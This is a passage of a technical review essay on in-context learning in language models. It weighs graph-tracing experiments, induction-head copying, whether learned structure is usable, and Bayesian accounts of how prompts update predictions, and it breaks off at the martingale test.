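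The signal's effect is less clear. A prompt that contains only a walk on the ring has no information about which words the grid places next to apple, so switching the model to a "grid" mode could not by itself determine which words it should favour. But the score also rises if the logits of the ring's neighbours fall, so the vector may just weaken the recall of the ring's pairs. It may also raise the grid's inner words, if the words keep the same places in all the prompts, because a walk on the grid visits these words more often. Either effect would help to explain why, as the paper reports, the vector was much less effective at raising the held-out neighbours.

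Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that Llama uses two mechanisms in parallel, one that copies transitions and one that infers the structure. Their results are consistent with this, but copying alone could explain most of them.

Switching off the copying heads doesn't show whether the model infers the graph or only copies word pairs. Accuracy stayed above chance after the ablations in both ICLR Blogposts and jackransome's replication, but the remaining accuracy might come from inference or from weaker copying heads. Removing the heads also impairs inference as well as copying, because inferring a graph requires information about which word came before which.

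### Straighter paths through a larger grid

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind and Princeton, came closer to the unseen-edge test in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. They gave Gemma-2-27B walks of up to 1,024 words on a six-by-six grid, then inserted five-word test walks. No four-word stretch of a test walk had occurred earlier in the prompt. The model gave neighbours and non-neighbours similar logits early in the prompt, but clearly favoured neighbours late in the prompt.

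The test walks were new, but they contained only word pairs the model had already seen. A six-by-six grid has 60 edges, so a 1,024-word walk crosses each one about 17 times on average. A model could therefore follow any of the test walks just by remembering pairs.

Hosseini and colleagues added a condition in which the test walk had appeared once near the start of the prompt. They reasoned that a model that relied on copying should benefit from the repeat, but the neighbours' logits changed by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. They infer that the model does not rely solely on copying and uses a learned representation of the graph. The result rules out a model that copies long stretches of text, but not one that copies word pairs. Such a model would gain very little, since the repeat only raises the number of times each step appears in the prompt from about eight or nine to nine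 or ten.

The paper's main subject is the path that the vectors take from word to word. Let xₖ be the vector of the *k*-th word at some layer, and let vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ be the step to the next one. The curvature at that point is the angle between successive steps,

cₖ = arccos( vₖ · vₖ₊₁ / (‖vₖ‖ ‖vₖ₊₁‖) ),

which is 0 on a straight line. Straightening is the average curvature in the first layer minus the average curvature in a later one. The idea behind the measure is that a straighter path is easier to extrapolate, which should help with predicting the next word.

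In layers 15 to 25, the test walks were straighter late in the prompt than early on, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. Three other measures of the path's shape changed similarly. Across five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 words, straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the neighbours' logits. However, two quantities that both grow with context will often correlate strongly when compared at only five points, and the researchers did not intervene to test whether straighter paths cause better predictions. On few-shot tasks, such as naming a country's capital after several examples, the vectors for correct answers showed no steady straightening.

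Copying the preceding word can straighten a path by itself. If the vectors for consecutive words have length one and are at right angles to each other, the angle between successive steps is 120 degrees. Adding half of the preceding word's vector to each word's vector reduces the angle to about 100 degrees, although the model has inferred nothing about any graph. As with the late appearance of the grid, copying at a constant strength wouldn't explain why the effect grows with context. Straightening is a sign that the representations have changed, but it doesn't show whether inference caused the change.

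### Transitions that never occurred

In their second experiment, Hosseini and colleagues assigned each node of a four-by-four grid four words with related meanings, drawn from categories such as animals, food and body parts. The walk moved between nodes, and at each node the prompt showed one of its four words at random. The model therefore received only the 64 words, in an order that depended on the hidden nodes.

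This makes a table of pairs much less useful. The grid has 48 ordered pairs of neighbouring nodes, and each can appear as any of sixteen word pairs, for a total of 768 word pairs. Even in the longest prompts, which have 2,048 words, each word pair appears fewer than three times on average. Gemma still learned to favour words from neighbouring nodes.

The researchers then withheld some word pairs. For example, if cat and dog belong to one node and bread and rice to a neighbouring one, the prompt might contain steps from dog to bread and from cat to rice, but never from cat to bread. A test walk at the end included the missing step. The model separated neighbours from non-neighbours 2.2 standard deviations better on these withheld transitions than it had early in a prompt, though 0.78 standard deviations worse than on transitions it had seen. The paths on the withheld transitions were also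 straighter than those early in the prompt, by 0.6.

Of the results considered here, this is the strongest evidence that a model does more than recall exact pairs of words. However, the paper's general measure compares the logits of all valid neighbours with those of other words. If the researchers used it here too, part of the model's success after "cat" may come from "rice", which it had seen in that position, rather than "bread". Reporting the logit of the withheld word alone would remove this doubt.

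A model also doesn't need the hidden grid to make this prediction. Cat and dog have similar representations from training, so an induction head that matches similar words as well as identical ones could look up what followed "dog" and predict "bread" after "cat". Olsson and colleagues had proposed that some induction heads match loosely in this way. Such a head goes beyond a list of pairs because it generalizes from one animal to another, but it doesn't represent the grid's squares or rows.

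*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* also provides evidence that copying heads can handle more complicated sequences. A table of pairs would not have been enough for its task either, but switching off the induction heads still reduced the two smaller Qwen2.5 models to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model became much less accurate but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. A model that succeeds at a task a simple table can't solve may therefore still be copying.

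Giving each hidden node four unrelated words would make the experiment harder to pass, because the model would have to learn from the prompt alone that cat belongs with, say, carpet and Tuesday. It might still manage this by mixing copies of the preceding words into each word's vector. Words at the same node have the same neighbours, so mixing would make their vectors more alike, and an attention head that matches similar vectors could use that similarity.

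In Hosseini and colleagues' experiment, every withheld transition lay along an edge of the hidden grid that the walk had crossed with other words. The prompt never put cat next to bread, for example, but other pairs of words showed that the animals were next to the food. The missing side of the square is a harder case because no pair of words has crossed that edge, and only the shape of the rest of the graph indicates that it exists.

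## Whether the model can use what it has encoded

A model could form an accurate map of the grid and still be unable to answer a question about it. Lepori and colleagues (February 2026) designed their experiments around this possibility. The model encodes the grid if a researcher can recover it from the activations, for instance with a probe. Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable for a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context, and inert if it does not. A flexibly deployable representation also plays a causal role in contexts other than the one that produced it.

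The same vectors can therefore be deployable for one task and inert for another. Suppose a model has read a long walk on the four-word ring and its mean vectors form a square. The square is deployable for continuing the walk if it helps the model predict bird or math after apple, but it is inert for finding the word opposite apple if the model doesn't use it to answer that question.

A representation is "deployable" only if the model uses it, although the word suggests that being usable is enough. A map that a model doesn't use because it doesn't process the question as being about the walk counts as inert. The definition also requires causal evidence, whereas Lepori and colleagues measured accuracy and geometry. Low accuracy suggests that a representation is inert, but a model can also use a representation and get the answer wrong.

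### Predicting after a short delay

Lepori and colleagues first varied where the walk appears in the prompt. In one condition, the walk is the start of the model's own reply, which the model continues. In the other, the walk is in the user's message, which asks for a valid next word, so a few formatting tokens separate the end of the walk from the prediction. They used the context lengths at which the geometry fitted best and tested 1,000 assignments of words.

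The open-weight models reliably predicted a valid neighbour when they continued the walk, but struggled when they had to reply to the user. Worse geometry can't explain the difference, because Dirichlet energy and distance correlation were almost the same in the two conditions, and the small differences favoured the user's message. Lengthening the context to 1,500 words or pairs didn't help.

This is good evidence that a well-formed grid is not enough for good predictions, but the delay would also make simple recall fail. An induction circuit needs an earlier match for the last token, and when that token is a formatting marker, nothing in the walk matches it. The model has to find the last word of the walk and then look up what followed it earlier. Even with a perfect grid, the model would have to find that word first, so the failure may have little to do with the grid.

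### Two steps down

In Lepori and colleagues' second task, adaptive world modelling, the prompt follows the walk with pairs of words that illustrate a rule, such as "two steps down". If box is two rows below apple, one pair maps apple to box. The model then has to apply the rule to a word that the examples left out, rather than just continue the walk. A walk doesn't reveal which way up the grid is, so the examples also have to establish what "down" means.

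The rules were one step down, two steps down and, on the five-by-five grid, two steps down and one across. Most prompts contained ten examples, but the two-step rule on the four-by-four grid has only eight possible pairs, so those prompts contained six. All the open-weight models performed poorly. Their best results, about 40 per cent for both the one-step and the two-step rule, were on the four-by-four grid.

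Guessing can come close to these scores. One-step answers are always neighbours of the word in the question, so a model can guess by picking any word that has appeared next to it in the walk. Twelve words on the four-by-four grid have a word below them, and a guess at that word is right half the time for a top corner, a quarter of the time for an inner word, and 33.3 per cent of the time on average. The average is 31.2 per cent on the five-by-five grid and slightly over 50 per cent on the lines, where most words have only two neighbours.

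For the two-step rule on the four-by-four grid, a model can narrow down the answer by elimination. The six examples use twelve different words and the question uses a thirteenth, which leaves three possible answers. Matsutani and colleagues point this out for their version of the task, and it also applies to Lepori and colleagues' version. The table gives the expected accuracy of this strategy and several others on the four-by-four grid.

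| Rule | Strategy | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step down | Any neighbour of the word in the question | 33% |
| One step down | Any neighbour that is not already the answer in an example | 59% |
| Two steps down | Any word not used in the examples or the question | 33% |
| Two steps down | An unused word exactly two steps away, in any direction | 80% |

None of these strategies requires knowing which way is down. The models scored 40 per cent, only slightly more than the simplest strategies would and well below what they could get by combining neighbours or distances with elimination. They therefore seem to have made little use of the information in the prompt, even the word pairs, which they could recall well enough to continue a walk.

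The rule was not the main obstacle. When Lepori and colleagues gave the layout in the prompt as a list of each word's coordinates, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models scored over 75 per cent on the four-by-four grid with both rules.

### The grid does not carry over to the examples

Lepori and colleagues then checked whether the words in the examples still had the geometry of the walk. They took mean vectors from the last stretch of the walk and from the examples, kept only the words that occurred in both, and compared the normalized energies. The energy was higher in the examples, so the words' vectors fitted the grid less well there than in the walk. They take this as a sign that the model wasn't using the grid to learn the rule.

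If Arditi is right that the grid is a byproduct of copying the preceding word, we would expect this loss. In an example, the token before apple may be formatting or a word from elsewhere on the grid, so copying it wouldn't place apple near its neighbours. To restore apple's place, the model would have to retrieve information from earlier occurrences of apple in the walk. On this view, the representations at positions in the walk reflect the grid, but apple's representation later in the prompt doesn't automatically encode its place there.

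The models may also have failed to connect the examples to the walk. To address this, Lepori and colleagues tried prompts with three rounds, each a 500-word walk on the same five-by-five grid followed by three examples of the same rule. Performance was still poor. But the words kept the same grid positions in every round, so the additional rounds did not show the rule applied to a new arrangement.

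### Reasoning models from 2025

The same paper also covers GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 2025 models that newer ones have since superseded. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they could also succeed by listing each word's neighbours and working out the layout in text, regardless of their internal geometry.

Given 1,500 words of a walk or 1,500 pairs, several of the closed models did much better than the open-weight models on lines, at least with the one-step and two-step rules. Their accuracy dropped sharply on grids. The two Gemini models answered almost perfectly when the prompt stated the layout, so they could learn the rule from examples. Lepori and colleagues also asked the models to describe the structure behind a walk, and counted an answer as correct if it mentioned a grid of the right size, even if it put the words in the wrong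 places. The models did well by this lenient standard, though not perfectly.

The reasoning models scored higher when they were told the size of the grid and that the examples mapped one position to another, but they still did not reach 100 per cent. So failure to recognize the problem accounted for only part of their difficulty.

Written reasoning had an inconsistent effect. Cutting Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning to 128 tokens, the lowest setting available, generally lowered its accuracy. Switching reasoning off in Flash sometimes raised its accuracy considerably, especially for predicting the next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that without faulty written reasoning, Flash relied on its internal representations, but they could not inspect those representations. All the reasoning models except Flash did well on next-word prediction, even though the walk was in the user's message.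 The delay that makes the smaller open-weight models fail is therefore not a problem for language models in general.

### Practice on other worlds

In September 2026, Matsutani and colleagues replied that models can use these representations if the prompt first provides some practice. Core Francisco Park, one of the co-authors, was also first author of the original graph-tracing paper. Their prompts contain up to 32 demonstrations, each a complete problem with its own walk, examples of the two-step rule, question and answer. Each demonstration puts the fruits in new places on the graph, and they call each arrangement a world. A model can therefore learn from the demonstrations what kind of problem it faces, but not where the fruits are in the final question.

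The experiment used five graphs: the four-by-four and five-by-five grids, a three-by-five grid, a grid of triangles, and a grid whose opposite edges join up. It left out lines, because on a line a model can often find the answer by copying the word two places back in the walk. It also excluded questions whose answer appeared exactly two places from the question word. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations in all nine models, six open and three closed, and the gains gradually levelled off. In the Qwen3 models, demonstrations helped even when they came from graphs of a different shape, so the models weren't just learning the graph's shape from them.

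The walks here are 48 to 80 words long, much shorter than those of Lepori and colleagues, which have hundreds of words or more. A 64-word walk crosses each edge of the four-by-four grid fewer than three times on average, so it may miss some edges. Without demonstrations, the probe for neighbours on that grid scored 0.78 at layer 20 of Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.5 for guessing. These short walks therefore produce much cruder representations than the clear grids that Lepori and colleagues found inert, and nobody has yet shown that demonstrations make those grids usable. The total amount of text is more similar, since 32 demonstrations include about 2,000 words of walks.

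### How much of the gain is elimination?

To test whether the models needed the final walk, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled its words, which destroys the information about neighbours. The three Qwen3 models did almost as well with the shuffled walk. Much of what they learned from the demonstrations must therefore have been something other than how to use the graph. Most likely they learned to answer by elimination, since the demonstrations show that the answer is always a word that the examples haven't used.

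On the four-by-four grid, accuracy is the chance of choosing one of the three remaining words multiplied by the chance of then choosing the right one. For a model that guesses at random, this is

3/16 × 1/3 = 1/16, or about 6 per cent.

If the model learns only to avoid used words, the first factor rises to 1 and accuracy rises to 33 per cent, more than five times as high as before, without using any information about the graph. Matsutani and colleagues measured the two factors separately and found that both improved with demonstrations. The second rose above one third, but only modestly in Llama-3.2-3B. They conclude that the gains come "in large part" from elimination.

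The results for closed models are more convincing. Matsutani and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus, limiting replies to 16 tokens. They turned reasoning off in GPT-6.1-Terra and Qwen3.7-Plus and set it to "low" in Gemini. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80 per cent accuracy. Shuffling the walk clearly lowered accuracy in the closed models, so they use the order of the words with little or no written reasoning.

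It is less clear that the models use a map. As the table of strategies shows, a model would score about 80 per cent on the four-by-four grid if it eliminated the used words and then chose a remaining word exactly two steps away in any direction. It would have to link two recalled pairs, such as apple to bird and bird to box. The model would be using the graph for a new task, but it would not need to know directions or arrange the words in space. Questions with several unused words exactly two steps away would show whether the models also know the direction.

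### Moving and erasing the map

The measures of fit barely changed in the Qwen3 models when demonstrations were added, which suggests that demonstrations don't help by giving the model a better map. The probe's score was also flat in the other three open models. In Qwen3-4B, 16 demonstrations moved the score at layer 20 only from 0.78 to 0.76. However, the directions that held the map did change. Matsutani and colleagues measured the overlap between the subspaces that the probes found, which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones.

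| Layer of Qwen3-4B | Overlap between 0 and 16 demonstrations | Overlap between 16 and 32 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 36 | 0.19 | 0.88 |

The high overlap between 16 and 32 demonstrations shows that the probes find similar subspaces under similar conditions, so the shift after the first demonstrations is probably real. But it is only partial, since a probe trained without demonstrations still scored 0.71 at layer 20 on prompts with 16 demonstrations.

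Matsutani and colleagues propose that the map moves to directions that later computation can read more easily. But any large addition to a prompt may shift the representations. Demonstrations with random answers would make a good control because they help the models much less. If they moved the map just as far, the move probably couldn't explain the improvement.

To test whether the model uses the map, the researchers erased it from the vectors of the final walk. They found the probe's subspace, removed the part of each word's vector that lay in it, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this 20 times. As a control, they removed equally large components in random directions. The table shows how much each intervention lowered the log probability of the right answer, averaged over the five graphs.

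| Model | Map erased, no demonstrations | Random, no demonstrations | Map erased, 16 demonstrations | Random, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Relative to random erasure, erasing the map did more harm when the prompt contained demonstrations in all 15 combinations of model and graph, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant. But in absolute terms, the harm from erasing the map rose in only eight of the 15, while the harm from random erasure fell in all of them. So most of the relative increase came from demonstrations making the models less sensitive to random damage. Only Qwen3-14B showed a clear rise in the average effect of erasing the map.

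Even the largest of these averages for the map with demonstrations, 0.13, corresponds to a drop of only about 12 per cent in the probability of the right answer. But the erasure was far from complete, since a new probe at layer 20 of Qwen3-4B still scored about 0.7 afterwards. The experiment supports a modest causal role for the map but can't show how large.

Two other measurements suggest that demonstrations lead the model to use the walk. The energy of the words in the examples falls, meaning that they fit the graph better, whereas Lepori and colleagues found a loss of structure. Attention at the position where the model starts its answer also shifts from the examples towards the walk, mainly in the middle and later layers. We would have less reason to expect either change if the model had learned only to rule out words already used.

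Demonstrations also helped on tasks with no hidden grid of words: choosing actions on web pages, predicting legal moves in the board game Othello and solving ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The puzzle results are weak evidence about whether models use hidden structure. The models rarely solved a whole puzzle, so Matsutani and colleagues measured the share of cells the models coloured correctly. Copying the input grid unchanged scores 51.4 per cent on this measure for ARC-AGI-1 and 57.2 per cent for ARC-AGI-2. A model whose score rose from 30 to 50 per cent would still do worse than copying the input, and it might have learned only how to format its answer.

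### Why a model might fail

The model may have no map to use. If the grid is only a byproduct of recalling pairs, nothing in the model represents "two steps down", and the grid exists only in the averages researchers compute. This would explain why the structure fades outside the walk. But the pairs contain enough information to work out the layout, so the lack of a map can't fully explain why the open-weight models score below strategies based on neighbours and elimination.

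A model may instead fail to recognize that the examples are about the walk. The best support for this explanation comes from the closed models, since practice on other arrangements helped them and the benefit depended on an intact final walk. The original prompts don't tell the model to treat the words as places, and similar tasks are uncommon in ordinary text. This explanation is harder to assess for the smaller open models because of elimination.

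Structure can also appear too late in the network for the model to use it. When the model processes a later word, each layer can use an earlier word's vector only as it stood at the same depth. In the published plots of Llama-3.1-8B, the grid is clear at layer 26 of 32. If it became readable only there, the model would have just the last six layers to find a word's place, apply the rule and retrieve the answer when asked a question after the walk. Lepori and colleagues suggest training models, or intervening on them, so that earlier layers can also use the information. Written reasoning can get around this limit because each word the model writes passes through all the layers again.

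*Emergent Structured Representations Support* (2026) shows that models sometimes use such structure. In its experiments, models infer a concept from a description after a few demonstrations. A shared subspace forms in the middle to late layers, and interventions show that it contributes to the answer. The models may use the structure because the demonstrations state the task explicitly.

Listing the coordinates may work so much better than a walk partly because of how models read back facts that a prompt states directly. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear", and recorded how the vector at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. Averaged over many lists, this change gives a direction that roughly means "the second fact", whatever the names. Zhou then added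 such directions to the vectors for questions about new lists of four facts. Qwen2.5-7B answered with the intended fact 84 per cent of the time, Gemma 3 4B 54 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 36 per cent, whereas random directions almost never worked.

A list of coordinates suits this method because each word appears once, in a definite place. A long walk repeats apple dozens of times without ever stating which word lies two steps below it, so the model has no single fact to find. Zhou tested only lists and short paragraphs, so extending the result to walks is a conjecture. The experiments also show that the range of usable layers can be narrow. In Gemma 3 4B, one of the models Lepori and colleagues tested, adding the direction selected the intended fact in 44 per cent of cases at one layer and in none at the next.

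## Selecting a hypothesis from a fixed prior

In Matsutani and colleagues' experiments, practice on other arrangements improved the models' answers, although it gave no information about where the words were in the final question. Perhaps the models could already represent the right kind of hypothesis, and practice helped them select it. Bayesian accounts extend this explanation to in-context learning in general. On these accounts, training gives a model a set of hypotheses with initial probabilities, and a prompt only shifts probability among them.

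### Averaging over latents

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits this interpretation to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their example is a prompt that gives Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, and breaks off after "Marie Curie was". To continue correctly, a model has to work out that the task is to name nationalities. Xie and colleagues call the unstated task a latent concept, and they write the probability of an output as an average over concepts *c*:

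p(output | prompt) = Σ_c p(output | c, prompt) p(c | prompt).

The first factor is the prediction that follows from concept *c*. The second is the posterior probability of *c*, which is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the prompt under *c*. If the posterior concentrates on one concept as examples accumulate, the model behaves as if it had selected that concept.

Suppose a learner knows that apple, bird, sand and math form a ring, but not their order. Only three rings are possible, differing in which word lies opposite apple, and the learner gives each a probability of one third. A step from apple to bird rules out the ring with bird opposite apple and leaves the other two equally likely. The learner then expects apple to lead to bird with probability 1/2, and to sand or math with probability 1/4 each. If the walk next moves from bird to sand, only the ring apple–bird–sand–math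 remains. The learner can then predict that sand will lead to math half the time, although math has not appeared in the walk.

### What the theorem assumes

Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, in-context learning reaches the lowest possible error as the number of examples grows. Their main assumption is that each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes at random from step to step and determines which words are likely. A single concept fixes the transition probabilities for the whole document, and different documents may have different concepts. They also assumed that the language model has learned the resulting mixture exactly.

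The proof compares each rival concept θ with the true one, θ*. After *n* examples, the weight of θ relative to θ* has changed by a factor of

exp(n · rₙ(θ)),

where rₙ(θ) is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If every example is half as likely under the rival as under the true concept, ten examples cut the rival's relative weight by a factor of about a thousand. The difficulty is that a prompt joins unrelated examples, which creates transitions that are rare in ordinary text, such as "German" followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". The theorem therefore requires the evidence within each example to outweigh the errors from these joins.

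Two other assumptions make the theorem hard to apply to graph tracing. One is that the true concept belongs to the family the model learned in training, which is in dispute for a random grid of words. The other is that, under the true concept, any hidden state can follow any other with positive probability. If the hidden states are places on the grid, a walk violates this assumption, since most steps are impossible. The averaging formula might still describe what the model does, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes more generally that the theorem is not about arbitrary natural-language prompts.

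Xie and colleagues also trained small models on artificial text generated from five concepts. The models learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. But when the prompts came from five new concepts, a four-layer transformer failed to learn them. We would expect this failure from a learner that can only select among concepts it learned in training. The result is weak evidence about Llama, though, because training on only five concepts does little to make a model learn anything more general.

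### Too many grids to store

There are 16! ways to place sixteen given words on a four-by-four grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid doesn't change which words are neighbours, so each layout appears eight times among them. The number of distinct layouts is

16!/8 = 2,615,348,736,000,

or about 2.6 trillion. Picking out one of them takes about 41 bits of information. Because the layout is random, all 41 bits have to come from the prompt.

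A set of sixteen words has about 2.6 trillion possible layouts, more than 300 for each of Llama-3.1-8B's roughly eight billion weights. A different set of sixteen words would have another 2.6 trillion. The model can't plausibly have stored the layout that its representations come to match.

A learner could cover all the layouts without listing them if its latent specified only a family, such as "these words form a grid", and left the arrangement open. It could then learn the arrangement quickly from the walk. Any two words are neighbours in a fifth of the layouts, so learning that they are neighbours provides about 2.3 bits. If the edges were independent evidence, eighteen of them would be enough to identify the layout.

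The averaging formula applies to such a family, since each arrangement of words on a grid can count as one concept. But then only the general idea of a grid would come from the model, and the position of every word would come from the prompt. "Selection" is a slightly misleading name for this, because it suggests that the model already had the finished map.

### A prior over transition tables

The latent could also be much less specific than a grid. A transition table gives, for each word, the probability of every possible next word, and it contains no geometry. A Bayesian learner can start with a prior over all such tables and update it on the walk. With a common choice of prior, the Dirichlet distribution, the prediction takes a simple form. If word *j* has followed word *i* nᵢⱼ times, and *i* has had nᵢ successors in total, the probability that *j* comes next after *i* is

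p(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + 16α).

The number α is a pseudo-count. The learner acts as if it had already seen each of the sixteen words α times after *i*. A small α gives high prior probability to each word having only a few likely successors.

Suppose that bird has followed apple six times, house has followed it four times, and α is 0.1.

| Next word after apple | Before the walk | After ten successors |
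|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.063 | 6.1/11.6 = 0.53 |
| house | 0.063 | 4.1/11.6 = 0.35 |
| each of the other 14 words | 0.063 | 0.1/11.6 = 0.009 |

Mathematically, this learner averages over infinitely many tables, but it only has to keep the counts. An induction circuit that recalls a pair more strongly the more often it has occurred does much the same thing. For 25 words and a pseudo-count of 0.2, the Bayesian formula gives a word's neighbours a probability of k/(k + 5) after *k* appearances, as the weak memory described earlier does, plus a small share that it gives every word from the start. A copying circuit may therefore be how the network carries out Bayesian inference, so the two explanations of its predictions don't necessarily conflict.

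A learner with a prior over grids would make different predictions, even for steps the walk has already shown. If apple is in a corner and its neighbours are bird and house, a learner that has worked out the grid and knows the walk is random gives each neighbour a probability of one half and treats the six-to-four split in the counts as chance. The table learner's predictions follow the split. Checking whether a model's probabilities follow such chance differences would help show which prior describes the model better.

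### The argument that nothing new enters

There is a much more general argument that a prompt can only select, which doesn't depend on any experiment:

1. The model's weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt.
2. Fixed weights determine a probability for each next token after any text. Multiplying these probabilities gives every string of tokens a probability, P(x₁ … xₙ) = Πₖ p(xₖ | x₁ … xₖ₋₁).
3. Predicting the next token after a context is the same as conditioning this distribution on the context.
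4. Conditioning rules out strings and rescales the probabilities of the rest, but it adds no string that had zero probability before.
5. So a prompt brings no new hypothesis into the model.

The first four steps are correct, at least for texts that fit in the model's context, but they are also correct for any fixed program that predicts the next token. One example is a short program that starts with an empty table, counts which word follows which, and applies the formula with pseudo-counts. Its code never changes, it gives every string a probability, and its predictions after a walk are conditional probabilities. The argument therefore implies that the program had the hypothesis that apple leads to bird or house before it read a word, when it contained only a rule for counting and the number 0.1.

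The argument also applies to a program that always gives each of the sixteen words a probability of 1/16, which gives every possible walk a positive probability and learns nothing from any of them. The argument applies, too, to a program that can only represent lines at first and writes itself new code for rings whenever a walk returns to its starting point. If the rules for writing that code are fixed in advance, the whole program still defines one distribution over strings.

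The argument goes wrong in moving from strings to hypotheses. A distribution over strings doesn't determine which hypotheses a model has, because we can break the same distribution down in many ways. For example, we can treat the counting program as an average over transition tables, as a single hypothesis with a complicated rule, or as an average over complete strings, each its own hypothesis, and the predictions are identical. The argument shows that the weights determine in advance how the model will respond to any walk, but not whether they store grids, a general idea of a grid, or a procedure that builds something from the walk.

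To get more than this from the Bayesian account, researchers have to specify the latents and their prior, or at least identify some pattern of predictions that would count against the account, and they have tried both.

### Learning tasks that training left out

In the strictest version of the account, the latents are the tasks a model was trained on. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this on small transformers trained from scratch. Each task was a list of eight numbers, **w**, used to calculate a target from an input, with random noise added. The model received up to 16 inputs with their targets and had to predict each target from the earlier examples. The researchers varied *M*, the number of tasks in training.

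If the prior covers just those *M* tasks, the best estimate of **w** is a weighted average of them,

ŵ = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−Sᵢ/2σ²) / Σᵢ exp(−Sᵢ/2σ²),

where Sᵢ is the total squared error of task *i* on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the prior instead covers every possible **w**, with a normal distribution for each number, the best estimate comes from a standard method called ridge regression.

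With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the weighted average of stored tasks and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression, which can solve tasks that were never in the training data. The effect of further training on the same tasks changed at a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Further training brought the model closer to the weighted average below this threshold and closer to ridge regression above it.

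Raventós and colleagues call the second behaviour "non-Bayesian" only in the sense that it isn't the best response to the training tasks. Ridge regression is itself Bayesian, with a broader prior. Their result shows that a model isn't always limited to selecting from the tasks it met in training, but it may still be selecting from a continuous range of tasks that it extrapolated from them.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) puts the two behaviours into one framework, calling the first strategy the memorizing predictor (M) and the second the generalizing predictor (G). In one of the paper's three settings, the model sees coloured balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. The memorizing predictor averages over the urns in the training data. The generalizing predictor counts the colours seen so far and adds pseudo-counts, as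 the table learner does for the words that follow "apple".

They then describe the trained model as a mixture of the two predictors,

σ(η) M + (1 − σ(η)) G, with η = γN¹⁻ᵅ ΔL − ΔK.

Here σ converts η into a weight between 0 and 1, *N* is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much better the memorizing predictor does on the training data. ΔK penalizes the memorizing predictor for its greater complexity, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. More tasks make memorizing more complex, so the model generalizes for longer before it switches to memorizing. Kowalyshyn and colleagues penalize complicated graphs in a similar way, but they weigh the penalty against evidence from the prompt rather than from training.

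With only three fitted numbers in each setting, the formula matched the transformers' predictions closely. It explained on average 97 per cent of the variance in the regression setting, and the rank correlation in the urn setting was 0.97. The formula also led to a disagreement with Raventós and colleagues, who had found that models trained on very many tasks only come closer to the generalizing predictor as training goes on. In the urn setting, even such models drifted slowly towards memorizing.

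Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that we should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, not whether it is. This is sensible, but it makes the account more flexible, since a broader prior can fit behaviour that a narrow one can't. The framework has also been easy to test so far because two predictors account for nearly all of the small transformers' behaviour, and the test sequences were like those in training. For Llama, nobody can count the tasks in the training text or list the candidate predictors. By loose analogy, such varied text should favour general procedures over stored answers, which fits the count of layouts.

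### Prior and evidence in a language model

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied a similar formula to a full language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In most of their experiments, the prompt contained up to 128 yes-or-no questions, with answers that consistently fitted some personality, and they measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in the same way. They treated this as a choice between two latents, the personality and its absence. In some runs they also steered the model by adding a multiple *m* of a fixed vector to its activations. Their formula for the log odds of the personality is

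log odds = b + γN¹⁻ᵅ + a·m,

where *b* is the model's initial leaning, *N* is the number of examples, and *a*, γ and α are further fitted numbers. Prior, evidence and steering simply add up. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data.

The additivity is informative, because prompting and steering could have interacted in many other ways. But the test is less demanding than the correlation suggests, because the held-out data came from the same personalities at other steering strengths, and the researchers fitted averages over many prompts, not single responses. The formula also departs from Bayes' rule, because its exponent makes later examples count for less. If all the examples are equally informative, the log odds should grow in proportion to their number, but with α at 0.5, sixteen examples would count only twice as much as four.

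Another task in the paper is closer to graph tracing. The model had to classify sentences as positive, neutral or negative, but the three labels were swapped around, so it had to learn their new meanings from the prompt. The formula fitted here too. Three labels have only six possible assignments, which is less than 3 bits, and a model could easily consider each of them. We can therefore infer little from success on this task about a grid that requires 41 bits.

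### The martingale test

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) took a different approach that doesn't require guessing the latents. They considered data whose order doesn't matter, such as repeated tosses of a biased coin. A predictor is exchangeable if it gives every reordering of such data the same probability. De Finetti proved that an exchangeable predictor is always equivalent to Bayesian inference about some latent, such as the coin's bias. Exchangeability is therefore a reason to think that a particular kind of latent describes the predictions, which the general argument about strings didn't provide.

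Exchangeability implies the martingale property, which is easier to test:

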